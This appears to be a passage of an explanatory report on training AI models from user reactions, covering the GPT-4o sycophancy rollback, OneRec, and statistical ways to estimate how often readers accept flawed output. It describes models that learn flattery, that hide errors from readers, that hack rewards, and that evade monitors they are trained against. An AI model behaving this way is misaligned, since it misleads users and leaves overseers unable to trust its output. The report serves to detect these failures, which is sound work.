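These biases don't average out as random noise does. In a separate experiment, three annotators compared the same pairs of responses. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen annotator's verdict for each pair was about 71% accurate on pairs where all three agreed, which was as good as a model trained only on unanimous verdicts. Disagreement between annotators did little harm to training, in line with the theory of noisy signals.

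Nie and colleagues therefore use the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation only to help rank candidate responses. A model writes several responses to a user's message, the reward models score them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. The next version of the chatbot first learns to imitate these examples, then goes through reinforcement learning, in which the preference model supplies the reward.

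Ranking helps with the last two biases because all the candidates answer the same message, so the kind of conversation and the user's earlier mood should have little effect on which one ranks highest. But the preference for long answers and flattering endings can still decide the ranking. GRPO also compares responses to the same message, so it would have the same advantage. The main benefit of ranking is probably that it applies less optimization pressure, because the chatbot can learn only from responses that an existing model has already written.

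That protection weakens if the process repeats often enough. Meta's heart experiment also selected the best of a few responses, but it repeated this over roughly 10,000 training steps, using the updated model each time. The chatbot still learned to say goodbye. In the character project, the signals influence a new set of examples only once per version. Nie and colleagues credit ranking with preventing over-optimisation, but they also changed their data and limited win rates after V12, so the recovery does not show how much ranking contributed.

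Such habits can also spread without being rewarded, so a developer who notices one can't be sure that users are rewarding it. In another test, the researchers removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per response over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute the increase to the conversation history, because a model tends to copy the style of earlier messages.

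### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. By Sunday 27 April, the company knew that the model was behaving badly. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

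In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gives more detail about the training and the decision to release the update.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a response. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. It also changed how ChatGPT uses what it remembers about a user, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs reactions probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

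Two changes to training that are harmless separately could do harm together. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary reward scores an honest reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 0.5 points higher. If the thumbs reward has 30% of the total weight, the honest reply still wins, by 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Now suppose that another change to the training reduces the honest reply's advantage under the primary reward to 0.2. The honest reply would still win with that change alone, but with both changes the flattering reply wins by 0.15 to 0.14. A developer who tests each change separately would see no reversal, so a thumbs weight that was safe in one version may not be safe in the next.

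### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI says plainly that it added the thumbs reward, that it released a noticeably more sycophantic model, and that its checks before release did not stop it. It is less certain about the cause, calling its explanation an "early assessment" and saying that the changes "may have played a part". It also says that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. Neither post reports retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have been the most direct way to measure the reward's contribution. The incident is therefore good evidence that a company can train on user feedback and miss a serious change in behaviour, but weaker evidence that the feedback caused the change.

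The checks failed, according to OpenAI, because none of the offline tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The offline results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two responses and patterns of use, so they were closely related to the signal OpenAI had just added to training. If users reward flattery, as the experiments on flattering advice suggest, a more flattering model will do well both in training and in the A/B test.

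Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style, and according to OpenAI nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The company weighed a few people's impressions against favourable numbers and decided to release the update, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight, let some users try models early, and revise its use of feedback to emphasise long-term satisfaction.

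The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* (February 2026) relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times*. It describes training on millions of users' choices between two slightly different responses, and says that the share of people returning each day and week had become the decisive measure of ChatGPT's success. It also says that managers overrode an internal team's warning about sycophancy in a planned update. If that was the April update, the team had identified the problem more clearly than OpenAI's post suggests, though perhaps not in the hands-on testing that the post describes.

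The reported focus on return rates also matters for the promised remedy, because a developer can't measure long-term satisfaction by retention alone. Someone who returns every day may be satisfied or may have become dependent. When OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users objected that it restored access for paying subscribers. It retired the model in February 2026, citing declining use. According to the *Journal*, officials had also said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

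OpenAI has since reported much less sycophancy in GPT-5. According to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, sycophantic answers in the company's targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of live use, they fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* also cites a study by researchers from City University of New York and King's College London, in which GPT-5.2 performed substantially better on safety than GPT-4o. These results suggest that a developer can reduce sycophancy once it measures it. However, they compare whole models that differ in many ways, so they do not show how much thumbs ratings contributed to sycophancy in 2025.

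### The case for using reactions directly

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025), which describes Kuaishou's recommendation system, argues that relying on a reward model is riskier than training directly on users' reactions. A policy can exploit a reward model's errors, the report argues, while real reactions directly reflect what users prefer. It says in one place that direct signals avoid reward hacking, and in another only that they reduce the risk. Cursor makes a similar argument for training its coding agent on real users.

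OneRec chooses short videos for an app and its "Lite" version, which together have 400 million daily users. OneRec-V1 learned from a reward model that combined several goals. Running the reward model took a lot of computing power, so the team could use it to train on new recommendations for only about 1% of users. OneRec-V2 can learn from how long people actually watch.

Watch time alone would favour long videos, so the system compares each viewing with the same person's history. If someone watches 25 seconds of a 30-second video, it ranks that time against the times they spent on other videos of similar length. The top quarter of viewings in each training batch get a reward of 1. A video that the user explicitly dislikes gets −1, and everything else gets 0.

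The team compared training with the reward model to training on direct signals, using the same new architecture for both. The figures are changes relative to OneRec-V1.

| Measure | Main app, reward model | Main app, direct signals | Lite app, reward model | Lite app, direct signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.16% | +0.21% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.8% | +4.0% |
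| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +11.3% | +4.0% |
| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% | +15.9% | +7.7% |

Training on direct signals did slightly better than training on the reward model on time in the app, the team's most important measure, but clearly worse on likes, comments and forwards. The team attributes this to a difference in the rewards: the reward model combined several goals, while the direct reward came mainly from watch time. The experiment therefore compares two targets as well as two ways of learning. There was also no sign of the predicted hacking, since the version trained on the reward model improved on every measure in the table.

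In the main release test, which used only direct signals, OneRec-V2 increased time in the app by 0.467% on the main app and 0.741% on the Lite version. The model also had a new architecture and a longer record of each user's history, so the reward does not explain all of the gain. These measures are all forms of engagement, so they can show that people watched more but not that they were glad they did.

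The report has stronger evidence for on-policy data. With watching time as the reward, the team trained one version only on reactions to videos chosen by the older recommendation system, and another, with about the same amount of data, partly on reactions to OneRec's own choices. On the main app, comments fell by 5.0% and the number of videos viewed fell slightly with the first version, while comments rose by 6.4% and videos viewed rose slightly with the second. Nie and colleagues found a similar effect with chatbots, where training on messages sent to the latest version gave 10.6% more depth than training on messages sent to older ones.

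### Which failures direct signals could prevent

The argument for direct signals is convincing for failures that come from a reward model's mistakes. V12's reward model, for example, gave high scores to responses that made people use the characters less. The aggressive version's repeated goodbyes may have had the same cause. A user who typed gibberish and received a third goodbye would be unlikely to give it a heart, so training on actual hearts would probably not have encouraged that behaviour for long.

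Direct signals do not help when users themselves prefer the worse output. The users who tested the GPT-4o update apparently liked it, and people gave more hearts to Meta's more cheerful but less helpful chatbot. Training without a reward model would have followed those preferences more closely.

Reactions are also harder to use directly in a chatbot than in a feed. Every video in a feed produces a watch time, but chatbot users give hearts so rarely that only about one in eight batches of 128 live responses would contain one. This is why Meta needed a reward model.

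Feeds can fail in ways that viewers' reactions don't reveal. In OneRec-V2's main test, the new model handled only part of the test group's traffic. When it handled all the traffic in a smaller group, likes rose 15% and comments 29% on the main app, but views of "cold-start" videos, those too new to have much of an audience, fell 44.7% there and 36.7% on the Lite version. Cluster density, which presumably measures how similar the recommended videos are, rose 11.7% on the main app and 7.9% on Lite. The team found these changes because it measured them separately. Viewers can't react to a video that the feed never shows them, so the loss of new videos didn't directly affect the reward.

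## Estimating false acceptance without labels

The company reports described so far give acceptance rates but no false-accept rates, which can't be calculated from acceptance rates alone. If readers accept 78% of contract summaries, perhaps 80% of the summaries are good, and readers accept 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. But the acceptance rate would also be 78% if only 40% were good and readers accepted 90% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones.

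Several methods narrow the estimate of the false-accept rate by adding information, such as another signal about the same output, a batch of deliberate errors, or a total from an outside record. Each method replaces the missing labels with an assumption that training on acceptance can make false. Wang and colleagues' method for interpreting silence cannot estimate the false-accept rate because it assumes the rate is zero.

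### Two signals in two groups

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test without a perfect test to compare it with. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two imperfect tests can be enough. Researchers apply both tests to the same people in two populations, where the disease is more common in one than the other, and work out the error rates from how often the results agree.

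For contract summaries, the first "test" could be whether the reader accepts the summary, and the second whether the summary is unchanged a month later. The two populations could be short and long contracts. Suppose that 80% of summaries of short contracts are good, but 40% of summaries of long ones. Suppose also that readers accept 90% of good summaries and 30% of bad ones, and that 80% of good summaries and 10% of bad ones are unchanged after a month. The developer doesn't know any of these six numbers but can count how often each combination of test results occurs.

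| Signals | Short contracts | Long contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, unchanged | 0.582 | 0.306 |
| Accepted, changed | 0.198 | 0.234 |
| Not accepted, unchanged | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Not accepted, changed | 0.142 | 0.386 |

The first figure is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 for the good summaries plus 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 for the bad ones. Multiplying the rates assumes that the signals are *independent given quality*. For example, bad summaries that readers accept must be no more likely to stay unchanged than bad summaries they don't accept.

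Each column adds up to 1, so it contains three separate pieces of information. The two columns together give six, which matches the number of unknowns. To solve for them, let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of good summaries for short and long contracts, J the index for acceptance, and K the same index for the second signal. The signals agree more often than chance would predict because both respond to quality:

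yes-yes share − (share accepted × share unchanged) = q(1 − q)JK

For short contracts this is 0.582 − 0.78 × 0.66 = 0.0672, and for long ones 0.306 − 0.54 × 0.38 = 0.1008. The differences between the two groups supply the rest:

0.78 − 0.54 = 0.24 = J(q₁ − q₂)

0.66 − 0.38 = 0.28 = K(q₁ − q₂)

Multiplying these two lines gives 0.0672 = JK(q₁ − q₂)². Dividing the earlier results by this one removes J and K:

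q₁(1 − q₁) = (q₁ − q₂)²

q₂(1 − q₂) = 1.5(q₁ − q₂)²

One solution is q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.4. This gives J = 0.24/0.4 = 0.6 and a false-accept rate of 0.78 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.30, which is the correct value.

The other solution, q₁ = 0.2 and q₂ = 0.6, swaps good and bad. Readers then accept 30% of good summaries and 90% of bad ones, and the counts are the same. To choose between the two solutions, the developer must assume that at least one signal is more common among good summaries than bad ones. One is enough, because the developer can then tell from the data whether the other is too. If training pushed J below zero while K stayed positive, accepted summaries would be less likely than the others to survive the month. If both turned negative, the counts would look normal and the developer would choose the wrong solution.

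Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. These estimates agree well with the 3.0% and 3.3% that the tests had missed among 362 patients whose disease a laboratory culture had confirmed. Because all 362 patients had the disease, this check doesn't cover healthy people who tested positive, who correspond to bad summaries that readers accept. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but it is less obviously reasonable for two skin tests.

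### When one error fools both signals

The missing renewal clause is likely to violate the independence assumption. The owner doesn't know about the clause, so she both files the summary and leaves it unchanged for a month.

Suppose 10% of the summaries in each group have an error so well hidden that they get the same reactions as good ones. If 70% of the short-contract summaries and 30% of the long-contract summaries are actually good, the table of counts doesn't change. The method still estimates that 80% and 40% are good, with a false-accept rate of 0.30. The true false-accept rate is 0.50 for short contracts and 0.39 for long ones. More data would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figures, because the method can only distinguish summaries that seem fine to users from those that don't.

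Weaker dependence also distorts the estimates. In this table, the true values are those of the original example, and only the share of bad summaries that pass both signals varies.

| Bad summaries that pass both signals | Estimated false-accept rate | Same rate for the second signal | Estimated share good, short | Estimated share good, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (independent) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 40% |
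| 6% | 0.26 | 0.05 | 81% | 44% |
| 10% | 0.20 | −0.02 | 83% | 49% |

The last row contains a negative rate, which is impossible, so the developer can tell that an assumption has failed. The middle row is also wrong, but its values look plausible.

Hui and Walter's method for two tests also requires the error rates to be the same in both groups. Readers may well miss more errors in long contracts. If they accept 20% of bad summaries of short contracts and 40% of bad summaries of long ones, the method returns 44% for both, which is higher than either true rate. It also estimates that 70% of the short-contract summaries and 35% of the long-contract summaries are good, when the true shares are 80% and 40%. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which concerns a test for tuberculosis in cattle, warns that assuming equal error rates for vaccinated and unvaccinated animals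 can make a study look more precise than it is.

Training on acceptance tends to violate the independence assumption, because many errors that readers miss when they file the summary will go unnoticed for another month. It could also make the error rates in the two groups diverge, if the model learns to make errors that readers are less likely to notice when the contract is long. A second signal works better if it doesn't depend on the same reader's impression. A dispute with the supplier is one such signal, although it might take years to arise.

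### Adding more raters

With three independent signals, one group is enough. Three yes-or-no signals have eight possible combinations, whose frequencies give seven separate pieces of information. This matches the number of unknowns: the share of good outputs and two error rates for each signal.

The usual method for larger numbers of raters comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which dealt with errors in patient records. The method starts with a rough guess about which outputs are good, such as the majority verdict, and uses it to estimate each rater's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the guess and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

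Suppose the current estimates are that half of all summaries are good and that three reviewers have these accept rates:

| Reviewer | Accepts good summaries | Accepts bad summaries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 10% |
| C | 70% | 60% |

If A and B accept a summary and C rejects it, the chance of that pattern is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216 for a good summary and 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.012 for a bad one. The summary is therefore about 95% likely to be good. In the next round, the method counts it as 95% of a good summary and 5% of a bad one when updating the reviewers' error rates.

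Acceptance logs seldom suit this method, because each output usually has only one user. Developers can instead ask AI models to judge the outputs, but those models often make the same mistakes.

Asking one model to judge the same answer repeatedly adds very little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge 250 answers to reasoning questions, ten times each under three prompts. On the easier of the two question sets, ten verdicts from a model contained as much information as one or two independent ones. A statistical model that assumed independence treated a judge's consistency as evidence of accuracy. It underestimated the combined error rate in all 42 settings, typically by about 31 percentage points, and its 95% intervals for the false-accept rate never contained the true value.

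Zhang and Martinez then added a term for the correlation between repeated verdicts. On the easier set, the intervals for the false-accept rate now contained the true value in about 90% of settings, but they averaged 53 percentage points wide. When a judge's J was below 0.2, the method sorted right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing. Labelling 10% of the answers helped much more, cutting the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12 percentage points to 3 in settings with a positive J. They chose the labelled answers to match the true mix of right and wrong, so a random sample would help somewhat less.

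Judges from different companies also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, then

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 are worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these questions may have been ambiguous, since Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Dawid and Skene's method and votes weighted by accuracy recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that another panel of ten judges was worth about 3.5 independent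 ones. Errors were even more closely correlated among the most accurate models, so choosing better judges may not solve the problem.

### Testing for independence

A developer can sometimes detect dependence between raters without labels. Four raters form four possible trios, each of which gives its own estimate of the share of good outputs. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) compares these estimates, which should agree if all the raters are independent. In *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) treats estimates that make no algebraic sense, like the negative rate above, as a sign that a trio's errors are too closely related, and rejects that trio. But he also finds that this check can miss slight correlations between raters.

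Raters can also be designed to be more independent. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) describes classifiers trained on separate data and features. Their error correlations were around 0.01, on a measure that would reach 0.24 for identical classifiers with 60% accuracy. A company could try something similar by having one reviewer check a summary against the contract and another check it against the firm's payment records. It cannot do this with ordinary readers, who all see the same polished summary and mostly haven't read the contract.

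No test based only on agreement can rule out every kind of dependence, as Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. If good and bad outputs produce the same mix of verdicts, any share of good outputs from 0% to 100% fits the data. Assuming that good outputs are at least as likely as bad ones to get a yes doesn't help, because the two could still be equally likely. Ruling out that case requires either an assumption about how raters make errors or information from outside the verdicts.

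*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) recommends human checks of a random sample where the budget allows. In one of its simulations, the average error of an estimate from three judges rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges became less independent. With human checks of a random 10% of cases, the error stayed below 1 point. The human checks depend on random selection, which the developer controls, so they work even if the judges all share a blind spot. But the reviewers must know the right answer, and for contracts that again means paying a lawyer.

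### Alarms based on disagreement

Disagreement can prove that at least one reviewer is unreliable, even if we don't know whether the reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 summaries, and the developer requires each to be right on at least 80% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. If the first accepts 90 summaries and the second accepts 40, at least one of them must have missed that requirement.

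The first reviewer rejected only ten summaries, so if that reviewer meets the standard, at most 12 are bad. The second accepted only 40, so if that reviewer meets the standard, at most 50 are good. If both met it, there could be at most 62 summaries in total. There are 100, so at least one reviewer must have failed, although we can't tell which from the counts.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, turns this reasoning into an alarm for AI judges. The alarm considers every possible count of questions for which each verdict is correct, and goes off only if none would let all the judges meet a chosen accuracy standard. If the questions have right answers, there are no false alarms. In his example, two judges compare 25 pairs of chatbot answers, and each can prefer either answer or call a tie. A standard of at least 50% correct on each kind of verdict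 would have triggered the alarm.

A silent alarm is much less informative. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) calculates in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* that the alarm for those 25 pairs would go off only if the standard were above 46%, even though one of the graders had agreed with human experts on just 14% of ties. The alarm also cannot detect a mistake that all the judges make.

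A developer could treat acceptance and a later signal as the two raters. If training raised acceptance to 95% while only half the summaries survived the month, the alarm would go off, proving that at least one of the signals no longer met an 80% standard. But if the model learned to hide its errors so that neither signal caught them, the two signals' counts would move closer together and the alarm would not go off. Other measures of consistency have a similar weakness. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) notes that errors concentrated on the same items can raise Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability.

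### Planting known errors

The most direct way to estimate false acceptance is to show users outputs that are known to be bad. If the company puts errors into 200 contract summaries and readers accept 60 of them, the estimated false-accept rate is 60/200 = 0.30.

The developer can then use the ordinary acceptance rate to estimate the share of good output. Rearranging the acceptance formula gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for AI judges:

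share good = (acceptance − false-accept rate) / (true-accept rate − false-accept rate)

If readers accept 78% of ordinary summaries and 90% of good ones, the share of good summaries is 0.48/0.60 = 80%. Without the true-accept rate, the developer can still calculate a minimum. The true-accept rate cannot exceed 1, so

share good ≥ (0.78 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.69

At least 69% of the summaries are therefore good. Chen and colleagues prove that no higher minimum is possible without more information. With 200 planted errors, sampling error means the true false-accept rate could plausibly be as high as 37%, which would lower the minimum to 65%.

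The calculation assumes that users accept the planted errors as often as they accept the model's own. A wrong company name in the first line is much easier to notice than a missing clause. If users accept 30% of the planted errors but 60% of the model's own, the correct minimum is only (0.78 − 0.60)/0.40 = 45%.

Ameur and colleagues studied the same problem with AI judges, whose error rates on one set of outputs may not apply to another. They cite an earlier analysis, which they did not rerun, of three judges assessing web-browsing agents. The judges recognised 84–88% of successes in the shortest third of the runs, but only 18–48% in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues then built a partly simulated benchmark with four agents and used the same error rates to correct every agent's score. The corrected success rates were off by up to 24.5 percentage points on average, and the correction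 never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 repetitions.

Training on acceptance widens this gap, because the model's own errors become harder to notice while the planted ones stay the same. A false-accept rate of 0.30 measured on last year's planted errors could therefore badly understate how often users now accept the model's own errors. Zhang also cites research finding that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect, so switching to a stronger model could widen the gap too.

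One could use more realistic errors, such as the smoothed-over deletions Don-Yehiya and colleagues used. Better still, a lawyer could collect mistakes the current model has made and show them unchanged to new readers. That requires some labelling, but many readers can judge the same collection. The collection will need replacing as the model changes, though perhaps not after every update, since the small models in Zhang's experiment mostly made the same kinds of errors after training as before.

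Planted errors can also test the independence assumption in Hui and Walter's method. If readers accept 60 of the 200 planted errors, and 20 of the 200 are still unchanged after a month, independence predicts that about six will be both accepted and unchanged. If all 20 unchanged errors were also accepted, both signals are failing on the same errors. Hossain and colleagues similarly suggest using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share.

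A company can't leave a false summary with a customer for a month, so it would have to run this test with volunteers. It could run the shorter test with real customers, but only if it told them about each error immediately. Volunteers who know that errors have been planted will probably read more carefully than ordinary customers, which would make the measured false-accept rate too low. The developer should also keep reactions to planted errors out of the training data, or the model will learn from the errors that readers accepted.

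### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and later counting how many marked animals are in a second catch. The same method, called *capture-recapture*, can estimate how many errors two reviewers both missed.

Suppose two lawyers separately check 100 summaries that readers have accepted. The first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, with ten errors on both lists. The first lawyer therefore found ten of the second's 15, or two-thirds. If the first lawyer found two-thirds of all errors, there are 30 in total:

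20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Between them, the lawyers found 25 different errors, so about five remain. If each error is in a different summary, about 30% of the accepted summaries are bad. To turn this into a false-accept rate, the lawyers would also have to check a sample of the summaries that readers didn't accept.

The method assumes that the lawyers work independently and that every error is equally easy to find. If some errors are obvious and others subtle, both lawyers will find the obvious ones, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. For example, if there were another 20 errors that neither lawyer could find, their lists would not change, and the estimate would still be 30 errors when there are 50. If one lawyer concentrates on prices and the other on deadlines, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high. Mistaken findings also distort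 the estimate, so the lawyers need to confirm each error.

AI reviewers would be cheaper, but Kohli's results suggest that they would miss many of the same errors. Training on acceptance worsens this problem for any reviewers who tend to miss what readers miss. As the model stops making obvious errors, the lawyers might both find the same eight remaining ones and no others. The estimated total would then be 8 × 8 / 8 = 8, as if they had found every error, however many hidden ones were left. A developer should therefore treat the result as a likely minimum unless the reviewers have divided up the work.

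### Checking against a known total

Sometimes a developer knows the right total without knowing the right answer for any particular output. Suppose a supplier reports that 300 of its 1,000 current contracts renew automatically. The assistant has summarised all 1,000 and mentions automatic renewal in 210 summaries. At least 90 summaries therefore omit a renewal clause, though the developer doesn't know which ones.

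This also gives a minimum for the false-accept rate, without a second signal or any assumption about independence. If readers opened only 40 of the 1,000 summaries for correction, they accepted at least 50 of the 90 that are missing the clause, or about 56%. If more than 90 are missing it, the minimum is higher.

Corrada-Emmanuel's alarm uses the same kind of arithmetic but has to consider every possible total. The check is stronger when the total is known. In his example, human experts called seven of the 25 pairs ties, and one grader called only three. That grader could have been right about at most three of the seven, or 43%. Because the total is known, we can also tell which grader fell short.

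A matching total is weak evidence of accuracy, because errors can cancel out. The assistant could mention automatic renewal in 300 summaries while omitting it from 50 that need it and inventing it in 50 others. The supplier's total also has to be correct and cover the same contracts. If the supplier compiled it from the assistant's summaries, the comparison would be circular, much as false warnings can corrupt the hospital records used to judge a clinical model.

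Training on acceptance alone does not reward the model for matching the supplier's total, so this check can keep working after the model has learned to hide errors from readers. The check can stop working if the developer adds the total to the reward, because the model could then earn the reward by mentioning renewal in the right number of summaries, regardless of which contracts they describe.

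## Noticing that rising acceptance no longer means better output

The methods for estimating false acceptance describe a model at one moment, but a company that keeps training its model also has to interpret changes in its acceptance rate. Suppose acceptance of its contract summaries has risen from 84% to 93%. The summaries may have improved, or readers may be missing more errors, as in the earlier invented example. The rise may also come from a change in the readers rather than in the model.

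### Keeping some users on the old model

Suppose half of the users are careful and accept 60% of summaries, while the other half accept 90%. If everyone uses the service equally, overall acceptance is 75%. If half of the careful users then leave, acceptance rises to 80%, even though the model has not changed.

A *holdback group* helps separate the model's effect from such changes. The company randomly selects some users to stay on the old model while everyone else gets the updates. If acceptance rises from 75% to 83% with the updates and from 75% to 80% without them, the updates explain only three of the eight points. The company can also compare how the two groups fare later. Higher acceptance combined with more cancellations or more disputes over contracts would be a warning sign.

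The comparison should cover everyone the company originally assigned to each group. If the new model drives careful readers away, the remaining readers will accept a larger share of the summaries, so the acceptance rate alone would make the new model look better.

Random assignment shows whether the model caused a change, but not whether the change was good, as OpenAI found with its A/B tests of the GPT-4o update.

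Continual training makes a holdback harder to interpret. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) points out that many long experiments compare the old product with a series of updates instead of a single change. At Composer's fastest pace, a 90-day holdback would measure the combined effect of 432 versions, and a bad result would not show which of them caused it.

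### Keeping a second signal out of training

A company can also track a signal that it never uses as a reward, such as whether a summary is still unchanged after a month. If users' error rates stay fixed, both signals should move with the share of good output. With J for acceptance and K for the same index applied to the second signal,

change in second signal / change in acceptance = K / J

In the earlier example with two signals, J was 0.6 and K was 0.7. If acceptance rises by six points because the summaries are better, the share that survives the month should rise by seven. If that share stays flat or falls, at least one of the error rates has probably changed. This check misses errors that neither signal detects.

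A lawyer's verdicts on a random sample are a better second signal, but a small sample can miss a large change in quality. If about 80% of summaries are good and the lawyer marks 200 from each version, the margin of error on the difference between versions is about eight percentage points. Halving that margin would take 800 summaries from each version.

Adding a useful second signal to the reward can ruin it as a check. *HackTrace* (2026), a collection of 173,561 labelled coding attempts, warns that training against a monitor can teach a model to hide the behaviour that the monitor penalises. The paper reports such evasion against a text-based detector. Repeatedly using the second signal to choose which version to release also optimises for it, though much more weakly.

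For code, the second signal can be a set of tests that the model never sees. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, treats passing the visible tests but failing the hidden ones as a warning sign. But some models in the study hacked and still failed the visible tests, so checking only the programs that pass would miss those cases. Writing hidden tests also requires knowing what the program should do, and for many products that knowledge isn't available.

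### The search bug that raised revenue

Two signals can also agree and both mislead. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave users very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Users searched again when they couldn't find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were so bad.

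Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so both measures seemed to show progress. To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of searches into three parts:

searches per month = users × sessions per user × searches per session

Kohavi and colleagues chose sessions per user as the key measure to increase, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often. A session starts with a search and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. Searches per session are harder to interpret, because fewer searches can mean that people find answers faster or that they give up. The experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't be used to measure improvement.

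In an invented example, a user has ten sessions a month with two searches in each, or 20 searches in total. Worse results raise searches per session to 2.2 and the total to 22, but sessions per user stay at ten, so the new measure shows no improvement. If the user later returns only eight times a month, the total falls to 17.6. Sigerson and colleagues cite a later experiment consistent with this example, in which Bing deliberately made its results less relevant. Users worked harder on their searches but gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

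But sessions per user would not solve the contract company's problem, because an owner who doesn't know about the missing renewal clause has no reason to stop using the service.

### Checking an early signal against a later outcome

Medical researchers often need a result before the outcome they care about is known, so they may use an earlier measure, called a *surrogate*. A cancer trial, for example, might measure tumour size instead of waiting to see how long patients live. The following invented example uses acceptance as a surrogate for avoiding a contract dispute within two years, with 1,000 firms randomly assigned to each group.

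| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that filed the summary | 700 | 900 |
| Of these, firms with no dispute | 630 (90%) | 720 (80%) |
| Firms that sent it for correction | 300 | 100 |
| Of these, firms with no dispute | 210 (70%) | 60 (60%) |
| All firms with no dispute | 84% | 78% |

Prentice set out a strict standard for surrogates in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment someone received must not help predict the outcome any further. By this standard, firms that filed the summary should avoid disputes equally often under both models. Acceptance fails the test because the rate in the table falls from 90% to 80%.

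To check Prentice's criterion, the company needs data on the later outcome under both models, but the surrogate was meant to make collecting that data unnecessary. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical trials, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) developed a way to combine several early measures into a single prediction of a later outcome. The researcher first uses older records to work out how the early measures predict that outcome. The researcher then calculates the prediction, called the *surrogate index*, for everyone in a new experiment and compares the groups' averages.

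With acceptance as the only early measure, the old model's records predict no dispute for 90% of firms that file and 70% of those that don't. For the new model, the index is therefore

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%

The index predicts a rise of four percentage points, from 84% to 88%, but the true result is a fall of six, to 78%.

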